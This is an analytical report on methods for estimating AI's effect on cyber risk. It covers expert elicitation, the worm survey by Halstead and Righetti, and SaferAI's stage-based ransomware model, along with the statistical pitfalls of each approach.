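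Matthew van der Merwe, in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

In the best-known precedent, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours in 2015, or at most about 56,000 customer-days without electricity. Van der Merwe's scenario is far larger, at 700 million person-days.

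One could try to estimate the chance of the larger attack by extending a power law from the smaller ones. Suppose an attack as disruptive as the one in Ukraine happens somewhere in the world every five years. The table shows how often an attack 10,000 times larger would happen for three values of the power law's exponent.

| Exponent | How much rarer the larger attack is | Average time between such attacks |
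|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (as for stolen identities) | 631 times | About 3,200 years |
| 1.0 | 10,000 times | 50,000 years |
| 1.5 | 1 million times | 5 million years |

We can't tell from a handful of small attacks which exponent is right. Extrapolating this far also assumes that large blackouts are just bigger versions of small ones, which Van der Merwe's analysis gives reason to doubt. He considers two routes to the $100 billion blackout, one that physically damages critical equipment and one that triggers a cascading failure and then prevents recovery. The main constraint on both seems to be the organisational capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, and neither has a single narrow technical bottleneck.

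Analyzing who could mount the attack is therefore more informative than a curve. The most capable states may already have the capacity, but outside open conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them. For these states, the no-AI baseline depends more on the chance of war than on technology, and it is unclear how much AI would add. For less capable attackers, the baseline is probably close to zero, and any AI system that changed this would probably also create more serious risks in other areas. Van der Merwe therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards. He thinks attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which look qualitatively easier, may be more useful thresholds.

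Estimates of the damage vary as well. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, in which hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. The economic loss is as much as $1 trillion, or about $10,750 per person, compared with $1,000 per person in van der Merwe's scenario. Differences in how long the power stays off could explain much of the gap. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) uses blackouts after hurricanes to question the common fear that a cyberattack on the grid would lead to widespread unrest.

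The American Academy of Actuaries observes that many studies use scenarios because there are too few past events to estimate extreme losses, but that most of these scenarios are hard to compare. Scenarios also usually describe how severe an attack would be without estimating how likely it is, so a risk model can take severity from them but needs another source for frequency.

### RAND's estimates of exposure

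RAND's 2018 study of cyber risk has the same gap on a global scale. Its three models differ in how they estimate the value that attacks could destroy or steal.

| Model | Basis for the share of value at risk | Direct costs | Total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An analysis of about 50 Dutch companies by the consultancy Deloitte | $275 billion | $799 billion |
| 2 | Accounts of 4,447 listed companies, with all assets treated as exposed | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
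| 3 | Share of revenue lost in about 900 recorded incidents, applied to whole industries | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion |

The totals are about three times the direct costs because they include the effects on other industries. RAND calculated these effects from data on what industries in more than 60 countries buy from one another, according to *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator* (Dreyer, 2018), the tool that accompanies the study.

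The first two models leave out the probability of an attack, which can make an enormous difference to the estimate. Consider a town of 1,000 houses where a fire typically does $150,000 of damage. The town's exposure to fire is $150 million, but if one house in 500 burns each year, its yearly loss is $300,000. Using the exposure as the yearly loss would overstate the loss by a factor of 500. RAND's second model adds up the exposure of the whole economy in roughly this way.

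Model 1's direct costs of $275 billion look more plausible because they are close to the $200 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for businesses, but this closeness is not independent support for either figure. If $275 billion is what businesses would lose if every attack succeeded, a yearly loss of $200 billion would mean that attackers destroy or steal almost three-quarters of everything exposed. More likely, the Dutch data understate the exposure, the survey estimate is too high, or the two count different costs.

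Model 3 starts from real losses but can overstate the total just as badly. Suppose one company in 100 suffers a serious attack in a given year and loses 5% of its revenue. If all the companies are the same size, the industry loses 0.05% of its revenue. Model 3 applies the victim's 5% to the whole industry, which overstates the loss a hundredfold.

The security expert Bruce Schneier nevertheless called the study the best attempt he had seen to put a number on the problem (Schneier, in *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity*). Its method deserves that praise because it lets users change the assumptions. But Lukosiute and colleagues argue that the top of its range, $22.5 trillion or about 22% of world GDP, could not be a realistic yearly cost. RAND's abstract gives the top of the range as 32.4% of GDP, presumably because the world economy was smaller when RAND made the calculation.

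## Expert estimates

Scenarios can show how much a large attack might cost, but someone still has to judge how likely it is. No database records whether North Korea would release another worm if it had the means, or how many criminal gangs could write one. Analysts estimate such things through expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists.

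Baseline estimates should use expert judgement only where data are lacking. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues build their no-AI baseline mainly from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, which a specialist then reviews. They rely more on expert elicitation to estimate the effect of AI, for which there is little historical data.

### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, experts first answer the questions separately. An organiser then sends everyone the group's estimates and reasons without names, and each expert can revise their answer. The organiser may repeat this for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of the method's use in that field, counts the reduced social pressure as a major strength.

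The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi process that lets experts talk to each other. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain how to run it. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate.
2. The experts compare and discuss their estimates.
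3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates.

For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits is meant to reduce overconfidence. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organiser has to convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 10% and 30%. A simple way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 1.5, which gives 5% to 35%.

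*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop on malware that followed these steps. The experts estimated an attacker's chance of creating malware with the help of a language model, given the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. For each of five exercises, they had 7.5 minutes to read the material and answer, 5 minutes to discuss and 2.5 minutes to revise, which is very little time for such a hard question.

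### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, and the experts answer them in addition to the questions of interest. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) used the method with security experts and asked them, for example, how many new types of ransomware had appeared over the last year.

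Experts answer with a range and a median. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that determine each expert's weight. The calibration score measures statistical accuracy, or how well an expert's stated probabilities match the true answers. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by answering every question with a range of zero to a billion.

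If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 calibration questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside the ranges. If eight do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss at least eight only about once in 2,400 tests. The full method also checks how the true answers fall around the expert's medians.

The organiser multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score to get the expert's weight, and can exclude anyone whose calibration score is too low. If two experts have calibration scores of 0.5 and information scores of 2 and 1, the first gets twice the weight of the second. A third expert with very narrow ranges but a calibration score of 0.0004 would get almost no weight.

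### How to combine the answers

Most panels weight all experts equally, but the organiser still has to choose a formula for combining their estimates. Suppose three experts put the annual probability of a major attack at 1%, 5% and 20% without AI, and at 4%, 10% and 25% with it.

| Rule | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.7% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 4.6% | 10% | 2.2 |

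For an attack that would cost $10 billion, the expected annual damage without AI is $867 million if the experts' estimates are combined using the mean, $500 million using the median and $464 million using the geometric mean. With the same expert answers, the choice of method also changes the uplift from 50% to more than 100%.

The mean is right if each expert is equally likely to have the true probability. But the highest estimate influences it heavily, and here the 20% answer supplies three-quarters of the total. The median would be the same if that expert had said 90%. The geometric mean is sensitive to very small answers instead, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. If a fourth expert put the baseline probability at one in a million, the mean would fall to 6.5% and the median to 3%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.3%.

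No rule for combining expert estimates is best for every purpose, so a study should publish the individual answers, or at least show how the result changes under another rule. There is a good case for using the mean to estimate expected damage, since a minority who think a catastrophe is likely may not affect the median.

### How accurate are security experts?

In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the Classical Model from between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate on the calibration questions. Weighting experts by their performance on these questions gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting everyone equally. The advantage is smaller when researchers set the weights with some calibration questions and test them on others, which is the fairer comparison.

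There is much less evidence about security experts. In one test, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities after secretly replacing three of them, along with the reasoning behind them, with false ones. He objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can catch bad errors, but the test involved only one person and can't show whether the other nine estimates were correct.

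Training may help, but *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) points out that no one knows how soon trained experts need recalibrating. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, an empirical study in cyber security, notes that it is hard to judge experts by comparing their estimates with what happened, because analysts need experts most where observations are hard to collect. Someone who knows last year's ransomware figures may still be poor at judging the chance of an attack that has never happened.

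The time a study takes is another obstacle to testing. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say a Delphi study takes months of coordination, and explore whether a panel of language models could replace the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz propose checking whether the models are accurate on related questions with known answers, respond to new evidence, and agree with human experts. The last check is useful only to the extent that the experts are accurate.

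### The survey on worms

The most direct attempt to get a baseline and an uplift estimate from the same panel is a survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute on worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers. They argue that the main obstacle to such a worm is obtaining an "elite exploit", their term for code that infects a machine without any action by its user, gives the attacker administrator privileges or higher, and works on software running on more than 10 million systems.

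Respondents considered two scenarios. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the uplift scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The models in this scenario have no safeguards, and anyone can download them.

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Some were specialists in cybersecurity and AI's effects on it, recruited because they were easy to reach. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Respondents received a 16-page summary of the research that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

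The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents: 13 superforecasters and 8 experts, two of whom answered a shorter version. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. It repeated the questions about attackers' abilities and willingness, over 12 months instead of three. Respondents never discussed their answers or saw each other's reasoning, so the survey was neither a Delphi study nor an IDEA exercise. It also had no calibration questions.

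The table gives the median answers from the first wave. Halstead and Righetti report the probabilities with uplift and how many times higher they are than the baseline. Dividing each probability by that multiple gives the two baseline probabilities.

| Estimate for 2026 | Respondents | Baseline | With uplift | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more | Experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 | 29 points |
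| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 | 10 points |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 | $52 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 | $23 billion |

The groups agree fairly well about the ratios. They agree less about the differences, where the experts' figures are more than twice the superforecasters'.

The baseline damage figures look far too high. Halstead and Righetti call them implausible, because past attacks imply only about $1 billion a year. Smaller worms are unlikely to account for the difference, since the largest attacks probably cause most of the damage. The answers also fit badly with each other. Halstead and Righetti combined the same respondents' baseline probabilities with an assumed cost of $10 billion to $100 billion per attack, and got expected damage from the first large worm of $2.4 billion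 for experts and $1 billion for superforecasters.

The way the survey asked about damage may explain part of this. Respondents assigned probabilities to ranges of total damage, and Halstead and Righetti multiplied each probability by the damage in that range and added the results. In both groups, the median probability of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was about 0.1%. That probability alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected damage, yet nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Respondents could correct the calculated total if it didn't match their beliefs, but a total in billions is no easier to judge than a small probability.

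### Where the groups disagreed

Halstead and Righetti also estimated risk in parts. They asked whether at least one attacker of each type would be willing to release a worm, and whether a typical attacker of that type could develop the exploit and complete the other steps. The table shows the second-wave baseline medians for experts, then superforecasters. The last column is the product of the other three.

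| Attacker | Willing | Can develop the exploit | Can do the rest | Implied chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups and similar teams of ten | 60% / 90% | 1% / 25% | 5% / 50% | 0.03% / 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 57% / 18% | 27% / 70% | 55% / 95% | 8% / 12% |
| The most capable states | 35% / 5% | 94% / 95% | 98% / 99% | 32% / 5% |
| **At least one attack** | | | | **38% / 26%** |

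Individual hackers add almost nothing to the baseline, because both experts and superforecasters thought them very willing to attack but almost incapable of it. The two groups' totals are fairly close, but they attributed the risk to different attackers. Experts mainly feared the most capable states, while superforecasters saw more danger from criminal groups and second-tier states. Deterring the most capable states would therefore remove most of the baseline risk in the experts' estimates but little of it in the superforecasters'.

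Halstead and Righetti's own medians imply a 4% chance of an attack. They estimate a 4% chance that criminal groups would be willing to carry one out, compared with 60% and 90% in the survey, partly because a worm that spreads everywhere attracts police attention. This is why the gang behind Conficker, a worm released in 2008, never used it for a major attack.

Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, since the product may not match any respondent's view. With four experts, the median is the midpoint between the two middle answers. Some experts gave second-tier states a 1% to 5% chance of developing an elite exploit, while several others gave them more than 50%. One more expert from either group could have changed the result considerably.

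The median expert gave individual professional hackers almost no chance of completing the other steps, even with an exploit in hand. If that remained true in the uplift scenario, the exploits would add few attacks by the people AI was helping. The large uplift that the experts estimated must therefore come partly from other sources. Some respondents said that AI this capable would probably strengthen larger groups too, and others thought that unskilled attackers might cause enormous damage by accident.

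Respondents were asked to imagine a world where AI had reached a particular level. They could reasonably assume that it had improved in other ways as well, so their answers may not isolate the effect of elite exploits.

### When the same people supply both numbers

Each respondent gave both the baseline and the uplift answer, so an error in one probably affects the other. If someone overstates both numbers tenfold, their ratio is still right, but the difference between them is ten times too large. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) makes a similar point about choosing between security measures, which are still ranked correctly if all the estimates are inflated by the same factor.

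One could therefore keep the survey's ratios and discard its baseline. Applying ratios of 4.5 and 3.3 to the historical $1 billion a year gives added damage of $3.5 billion and $2.3 billion, instead of $52 billion and $23 billion. Both results fall within the range of $1 billion to $10 billion that Halstead and Righetti's model of the first major attack gives. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because the model uses many of the same respondents' answers.

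Errors don't always cancel out in the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it. A respondent who overestimates the baseline probability may understate the ratio, because no probability can exceed 100%. For example, a respondent who puts the baseline at 40% can't report a ratio above 2.5, while one who puts it at 1% can report a tenfold increase.

Linked errors also affect how uncertain the ratio is. Suppose the baseline and uplift estimates could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The ratio could then be wrong by a factor of about 4.7 if the errors are independent, but it is exact if they are identical. The actual uncertainty is probably somewhere in between, and analysts can estimate it only if they record which two answers came from the same person.

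The malware workshop gave its experts a baseline probability of 25%, taken from professional forecasters in another study, and asked them to estimate only the chance of success with AI. All the experts therefore started from the same baseline, but any error in it could affect all their estimates. A better design might have one panel estimate the baseline and give the full range of its answers to a second panel.

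### A baseline that already contains AI

The survey's baseline includes the AI of 2025, so it can't serve directly as a no-AI baseline. Frontier models that year were already good at finding software flaws, though still weak at writing exploits for them.

To convert the result to a baseline without AI, an analyst would need to know how much AI had already changed the risk. If the AI of 2025 had raised the chance of a major worm by 10%, a threefold increase over the survey's baseline would be a 3.3-fold increase over a world without AI. If AI had helped defenders more than attackers and lowered the chance by 10%, the increase would be 2.7-fold. The correction may well be small for worms, because AI had not yet removed the main obstacle, but the survey had no question about AI's existing effect.

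The starting point also changed between the waves, because "no further improvements" meant freezing AI at its summer 2025 level in the first wave and at the following winter's level in the second. Halstead and Righetti ran the second wave partly so that respondents could take account of a new Anthropic report on the misuse of its models. They also changed the time frame, so a comparison of the waves can't isolate the report's effect on the estimates.

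Respondents also forecast when AI would reach the level in the uplift scenario. The study gives two dates for each group's median forecast, 2031 and 2032 for experts and 2029 and 2030 for superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates are probably too late because of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two for the same flaws after several hundred attempts.

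Halstead and Righetti don't think Mythos has met their condition, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards when they wrote. None of Mythos's published exploits had every feature of an elite exploit, and the results came from Anthropic's own expert teams rather than moderately skilled hackers. But they can't rule out that a freely available model of the same ability would meet the condition. If it would, the respondents underestimated the speed of AI progress by several years. That would be a reason to prepare for the uplift scenario sooner, but it wouldn't help in choosing between 12% and 5% as the baseline chance of a $10 billion worm.

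## Models that follow an attack step by step

The worm survey divided an attack into the will to attack, the exploit and everything else. Other models divide attacks into more stages, because AI may help with one stage but not another. For example, a system that writes flawless deceptive emails may not be able to help a thief move the stolen money.

A stage's success rate without AI also limits how much AI can improve it. If a stage already works 90% of the time, even perfect AI can make it only 11% more likely to work. If it works 20% of the time, AI could make it up to five times as likely to work. Estimating each stage separately therefore shows where uplift is possible, which a single figure for the whole attack can't show.

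### Attack trees and ATT&CK

Security analysts divided risk into parts long before they worried about AI. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method companies use to estimate their cyber risk in dollars, separates how often losses occur from how large they are, and breaks each down further. Attack trees, which Schneier described in 1999, map an attack, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it below.

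The chance that an attack succeeds depends on how the steps in the tree combine. Suppose an intruder knows two independent ways to gain administrator rights, which work 40% and 30% of the time. If either is enough and the intruder can try both, the chance of success is 58%. If both must work, the chance is 12%. If there is time to try only one, the chance is 40% at best.

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees for their nine risk models but decided against them. A full tree describes one particular network, so it can't represent every small company, and it may need more estimates than experts could supply. They instead took their stages from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK groups the methods under 14 tactics, which are aims such as gaining access or stealing data. The models include a tactic only if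 failing at it would stop the attack and no other stage already accounts for that failure.

Analysts have to judge how finely to divide an attack. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier to answer and reveal more about where AI matters. But narrow questions require the analyst to specify how the attack proceeds, and the analyst will miss routes that an expert might have considered when answering a broader question.

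The attackers, targets and methods listed in that paper can be combined in 560 ways. The SaferAI team narrowed these to nine scenarios by dropping rare attacks, near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations. They also excluded attacks where they expected AI to make little difference, which matters for interpreting the results.

### A baseline for ransomware against small companies

Murray and colleagues publish one of their baselines in full. It covers gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software, steal files and then encrypt the originals. The gangs are affiliates, which means they use an operator's ransomware and give the operator a share of each ransom.

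No one has counted these gangs, so the estimate starts with all affiliates of the leading operators and narrows them down.

| Step | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight operators | Three operators with 150 each, five with 50 each | 700 |
| Gangs of about ten people | Roughly a third | 200 |
| Target companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Both steal and encrypt files | 40% | 32 |
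| Break in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

The first step relies on a report that LockBit, once the most active operator, had 193 affiliates at its height. The 29% comes from a survey by the security company Sophos, while the share of affiliates that are gangs of ten is an assumption. The 40% that both steal and encrypt is also uncertain. Murray and colleagues chose it because it was the most directly usable figure, but other sources they cite found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using 90% would give 21 gangs instead of 10 and double the estimated damage.

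Murray and colleagues estimate that each gang makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt begins when the gang uses an exploit against a company, so scanning the internet for vulnerable companies doesn't count. Working time seems to limit a gang to about 150 attempts a year. Two other calculations, one from past successes and one from how often a gang needs a ransom to stay motivated, gave 350 and 400. They put most weight on the estimate of 150.

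The next table shows the chance of success at each stage, given that the gang has completed the stage before.

| Stage | What the gang must do | Most likely value | 90% range | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into one machine | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Execution | Run its own code | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
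| Discovery | Find important files and systems | 85% | 70–95% | 18% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 12% |
| Collection | Gather files worth stealing | 90% | 75–95% | 10% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with the hacked machines | 90% | 80–100% | 9% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% | 8% |
| Impact | Encrypt the originals | 80% | 60–90% | **6.4%** |

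Two preparatory stages, scouting for targets and obtaining tools, have a 100% success rate because defenders can do little to prevent them and because a gang that failed at either would never attempt an attack.

Few of these values come from direct measurement. Murray and colleagues found no data on how often exploits work, so the 60% for initial access is a judgement. The last stage has better but still indirect evidence, such as a report that 58% of backups fail when companies try to restore files from them.

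The damage from a successful attack consists of ransom payments and recovery costs. For ransoms, the model starts from an average payment of $106,000 in Sophos's 2025 survey. It treats this as a median and multiplies it by about five to get a mean, based on the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey. It then assumes that 30% of victims pay, a share supported by both Chainalysis and Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to ransomware. This gives $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, also based on Sophos.

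The ransom estimate may be too high. LockBit's affiliates collected $91 million from about 1,700 attacks in the United States, or about $53,000 per attack. But using that figure would lower the total damage by only 14%, because most of the damage is the cost of recovery. The recovery figure also varies from year to year. In Sophos's survey the year before, companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million reported an average recovery cost of $1.5 million, which would double the damage per attack.

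Multiplying the four risk factors gives the baseline:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This is about 0.02% of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they often had to narrow their scenarios to make them easier to estimate, so nine such models can't be added up to get a global baseline. Some would also overlap, since one scenario covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs.

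### Checking the baseline

The model implies that each gang succeeds about 13 times a year, which is easier to check than the separate figures for attempts and success rates. LockBit had about three victims a year per affiliate, and RansomHub, another operator, may have had almost six. The model assumes about 3,000 people in 700 affiliates, or about four per affiliate. At those rates, a gang of ten should have between 8 and 13 victims a year, so the model's figure is at the top of the range.

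The calculation that gave 350 attempts a year used much the same records but treated each affiliate as one person, which made gangs look far more productive. It was right to give it little weight. But the records contain almost no information about failed attacks. A gang with 400 attempts and a 3.2% success rate would have the same number of victims, so the data can't show whether attempts are frequent and usually fail or are rarer and succeed more often. This matters for uplift because AI that improves success rates has more room to help if most attempts fail.

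Murray and colleagues also compare ransoms. Their ten gangs would collect about $21 million a year. If all 3,000 people earned as much as these gangs' members, they would collect roughly $600 million, compared with Chainalysis's estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests the estimate is roughly the right size, though affiliates' earnings probably vary enormously.

One specialist reviewed each of the nine baselines, and Murray and colleagues usually accepted the reviewer's suggested changes. They acknowledge that reviewers who see a finished model may stay too close to its numbers. Having several experts build models independently would avoid this but cost more.

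### From single numbers to a simulation

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The arrows run from an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks to the number of gangs, their attempts, the stages of the attack and the damage. Entering a higher score changes the estimates for all the factors that AI might affect.

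Murray and colleagues then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws its inputs at random. They turn each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time keeps each person's optimistic or pessimistic answers together. After 100,000 repetitions, the results show how uncertain the experts are about average annual damage, but not how much damage varies from year to year. They recommend modelling rare catastrophes separately.

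A simulation is better than multiplying the most likely values because many of the distributions are lopsided. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they use a distribution with this mean:

Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If there could be anywhere from 1 to 55 gangs and 10 is most likely, the mean is 16. The $102 million baseline uses 10, so it probably understates expected damage even if every input is right.

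### Nine experts and a simulated panel

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect, and nine agreed. The panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Each expert followed the IDEA protocol and made 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so extending the study to the other eight scenarios would have taken a great deal of expert time.

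As in the malware workshop, the hardest task an AI system could solve defined its level of ability. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Some tasks were only loosely related to the risk factors they were paired with. For example, Murray and colleagues linked the chance that a victim pays a ransom to Cybench because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang could encrypt files, but many of the experts found it hard to generalise from the tasks to whether a victim would pay.

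The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert's estimate for the case with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert didn't take the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

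For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist then looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences carried through to the total. The human panel expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated panel, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

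Agreement on probabilities is therefore a weak reason to trust the simulated panel's totals. The simulated experts' estimates were also closer to one another than the humans' were, which could simply mean that five versions of the same model produce similar estimates. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions specified that it could solve all the easier ones too.

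### Seven scenarios out of nine

The table shows how expected damage changed in the models when attackers had full use of the best AI available in October 2025. At that time, the best systems solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

| Scenario | Attacker | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Largest increase |
| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Increase |
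| Theft of passwords for sale | OC2 | Increase |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against small companies | OC3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against large companies | OC3 | Decrease |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | OC4 | Increase |
| Sabotage of a large electricity supplier | OC4 | Increase |
| Espionage against a defence contractor | OC5 | Decrease |

Seven increases out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team left out scenarios where they expected little uplift. Most of the results also come from the simulated panel, so they are best read as a language model's estimates for attacks that specialists already thought AI would affect.

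The two decreases are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that current AI could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean. The baseline for the number of gangs, for example, ranged from 1 to 55, with a mean of 16. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely number from 10 to 11 but gives a range of 7 to 15, the new mean is 11, almost a third lower, even though the expert predicted a rise. The same problem could have reduced the uplift in the other seven scenarios.

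The models show no consistent pattern as to which attackers benefit most from AI. None of the four risk factors drives uplift in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the main driver. AI tends to help most with the initial access, execution and impact stages. In the ransomware scenarios, it didn't clearly help gangs move from small companies to large ones. Estimated damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

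Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the models for comparisons, such as which defences to prioritise. The published results support that caution. For ransomware against small companies, the simulated panel's 90% range for annual damage with the AI of the time runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The most likely value is $103 million. Comparing it with the $102 million baseline doesn't show whether AI made a difference, because it is the peak of a simulated distribution and the baseline is a product of most likely values.

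### Errors along the chain

Small errors compound when an analyst multiplies many probabilities. If seven stage probabilities are each 10% too high, such as 66% instead of 60%, the result is nearly double the true value (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). The ransomware model has nine uncertain stages, and the same error in all of them would make the result about 2.4 times the true value.

If errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, they partly cancel. Nine errors of 10% would then typically change the result by about a third. But someone who underestimates small companies' defences will probably do so at every stage.

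The stages also depend on one another. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, and gangs pass each of two stages 90% of the time against them but only 30% of the time against the rest. The average is 60% for each stage, and multiplying the two averages gives a 36% chance of passing both. The true figure is 45%, because most gangs that pass the first stage are inside weakly defended companies. Asking experts for the chance of passing a stage given success at the one before solves this problem if they answer correctly. Here the correct answer for the second stage is 75%, but an expert could easily say 60%.

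The model does not explicitly include retries after a gang fails at a stage. If a gang could make two independent attempts at running its code, each with a 50% chance, that stage would succeed 75% of the time and the whole attack 9.6% of the time instead of 6.4%. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a single probability that accounts for repeated use of a tactic, but they admit this makes the question harder to answer.

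The model also leaves out partial success, because it counts any attack that fails at some stage as a complete failure. Of the 2,000 attempts a year in the baseline, about 160 reach the last stage and 32 of those fail there. In these 32 cases the gang has already stolen the files and can still threaten to publish them. Gangs get into 1,200 companies and fully succeed in 128. If cleaning up after each of the other 1,072 intrusions cost $20,000, the baseline would rise by $21 million, or a fifth.

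### Attackers and defenders respond to profit

The risk factors can also affect one another. If AI doubled the success rate, ransomware would become more profitable and might attract more gangs. Companies that lost more money would have more reason to improve their defences, and the easiest targets might become scarce. Experts can try to allow for these effects when they estimate the number of gangs, but the model multiplies the factors without linking profits to how gangs or companies behave.

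Murray and colleagues calculate that each gang member earns about $150,000 a year after costs, five times the $30,000 they assume for a Russian cybersecurity professional. If money were all that mattered, many more people would already have joined. AI could bring in many new attackers if people stay out because they lack the skill, but it may change much less if the main obstacles are fear of arrest and the difficulty of finding trustworthy partners.

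Attackers have adapted to better defences before. According to the security company Secureworks, the average time ransomware gangs spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than a day in 2023, probably because defenders had become better at spotting them. The SaferAI models hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be reasonable for small companies in the short term, but it becomes less reasonable over longer forecast periods.

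### Would a direct question work better?

An alternative is to tell experts everything known about an AI system and ask how much annual damage they expect. They could then consider retries, new defences and other effects that the stages leave out, as well as evidence that benchmark scores don't capture. If experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages combine. A detailed model hides that disagreement because its designers have already decided how to combine the stages.

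The main argument for the detailed model is that it asks experts narrow questions, which they find easier to answer, and shows where the risk comes from. A company that knows only that AI adds $50 million in damage can't tell whether to spend money on patching software or protecting backups. A direct estimate is also harder to challenge, because two experts who give the same total may have imagined different attacks. But Murray and colleagues concede that narrow questions can have this problem too, since experts may picture different methods for the same stage.

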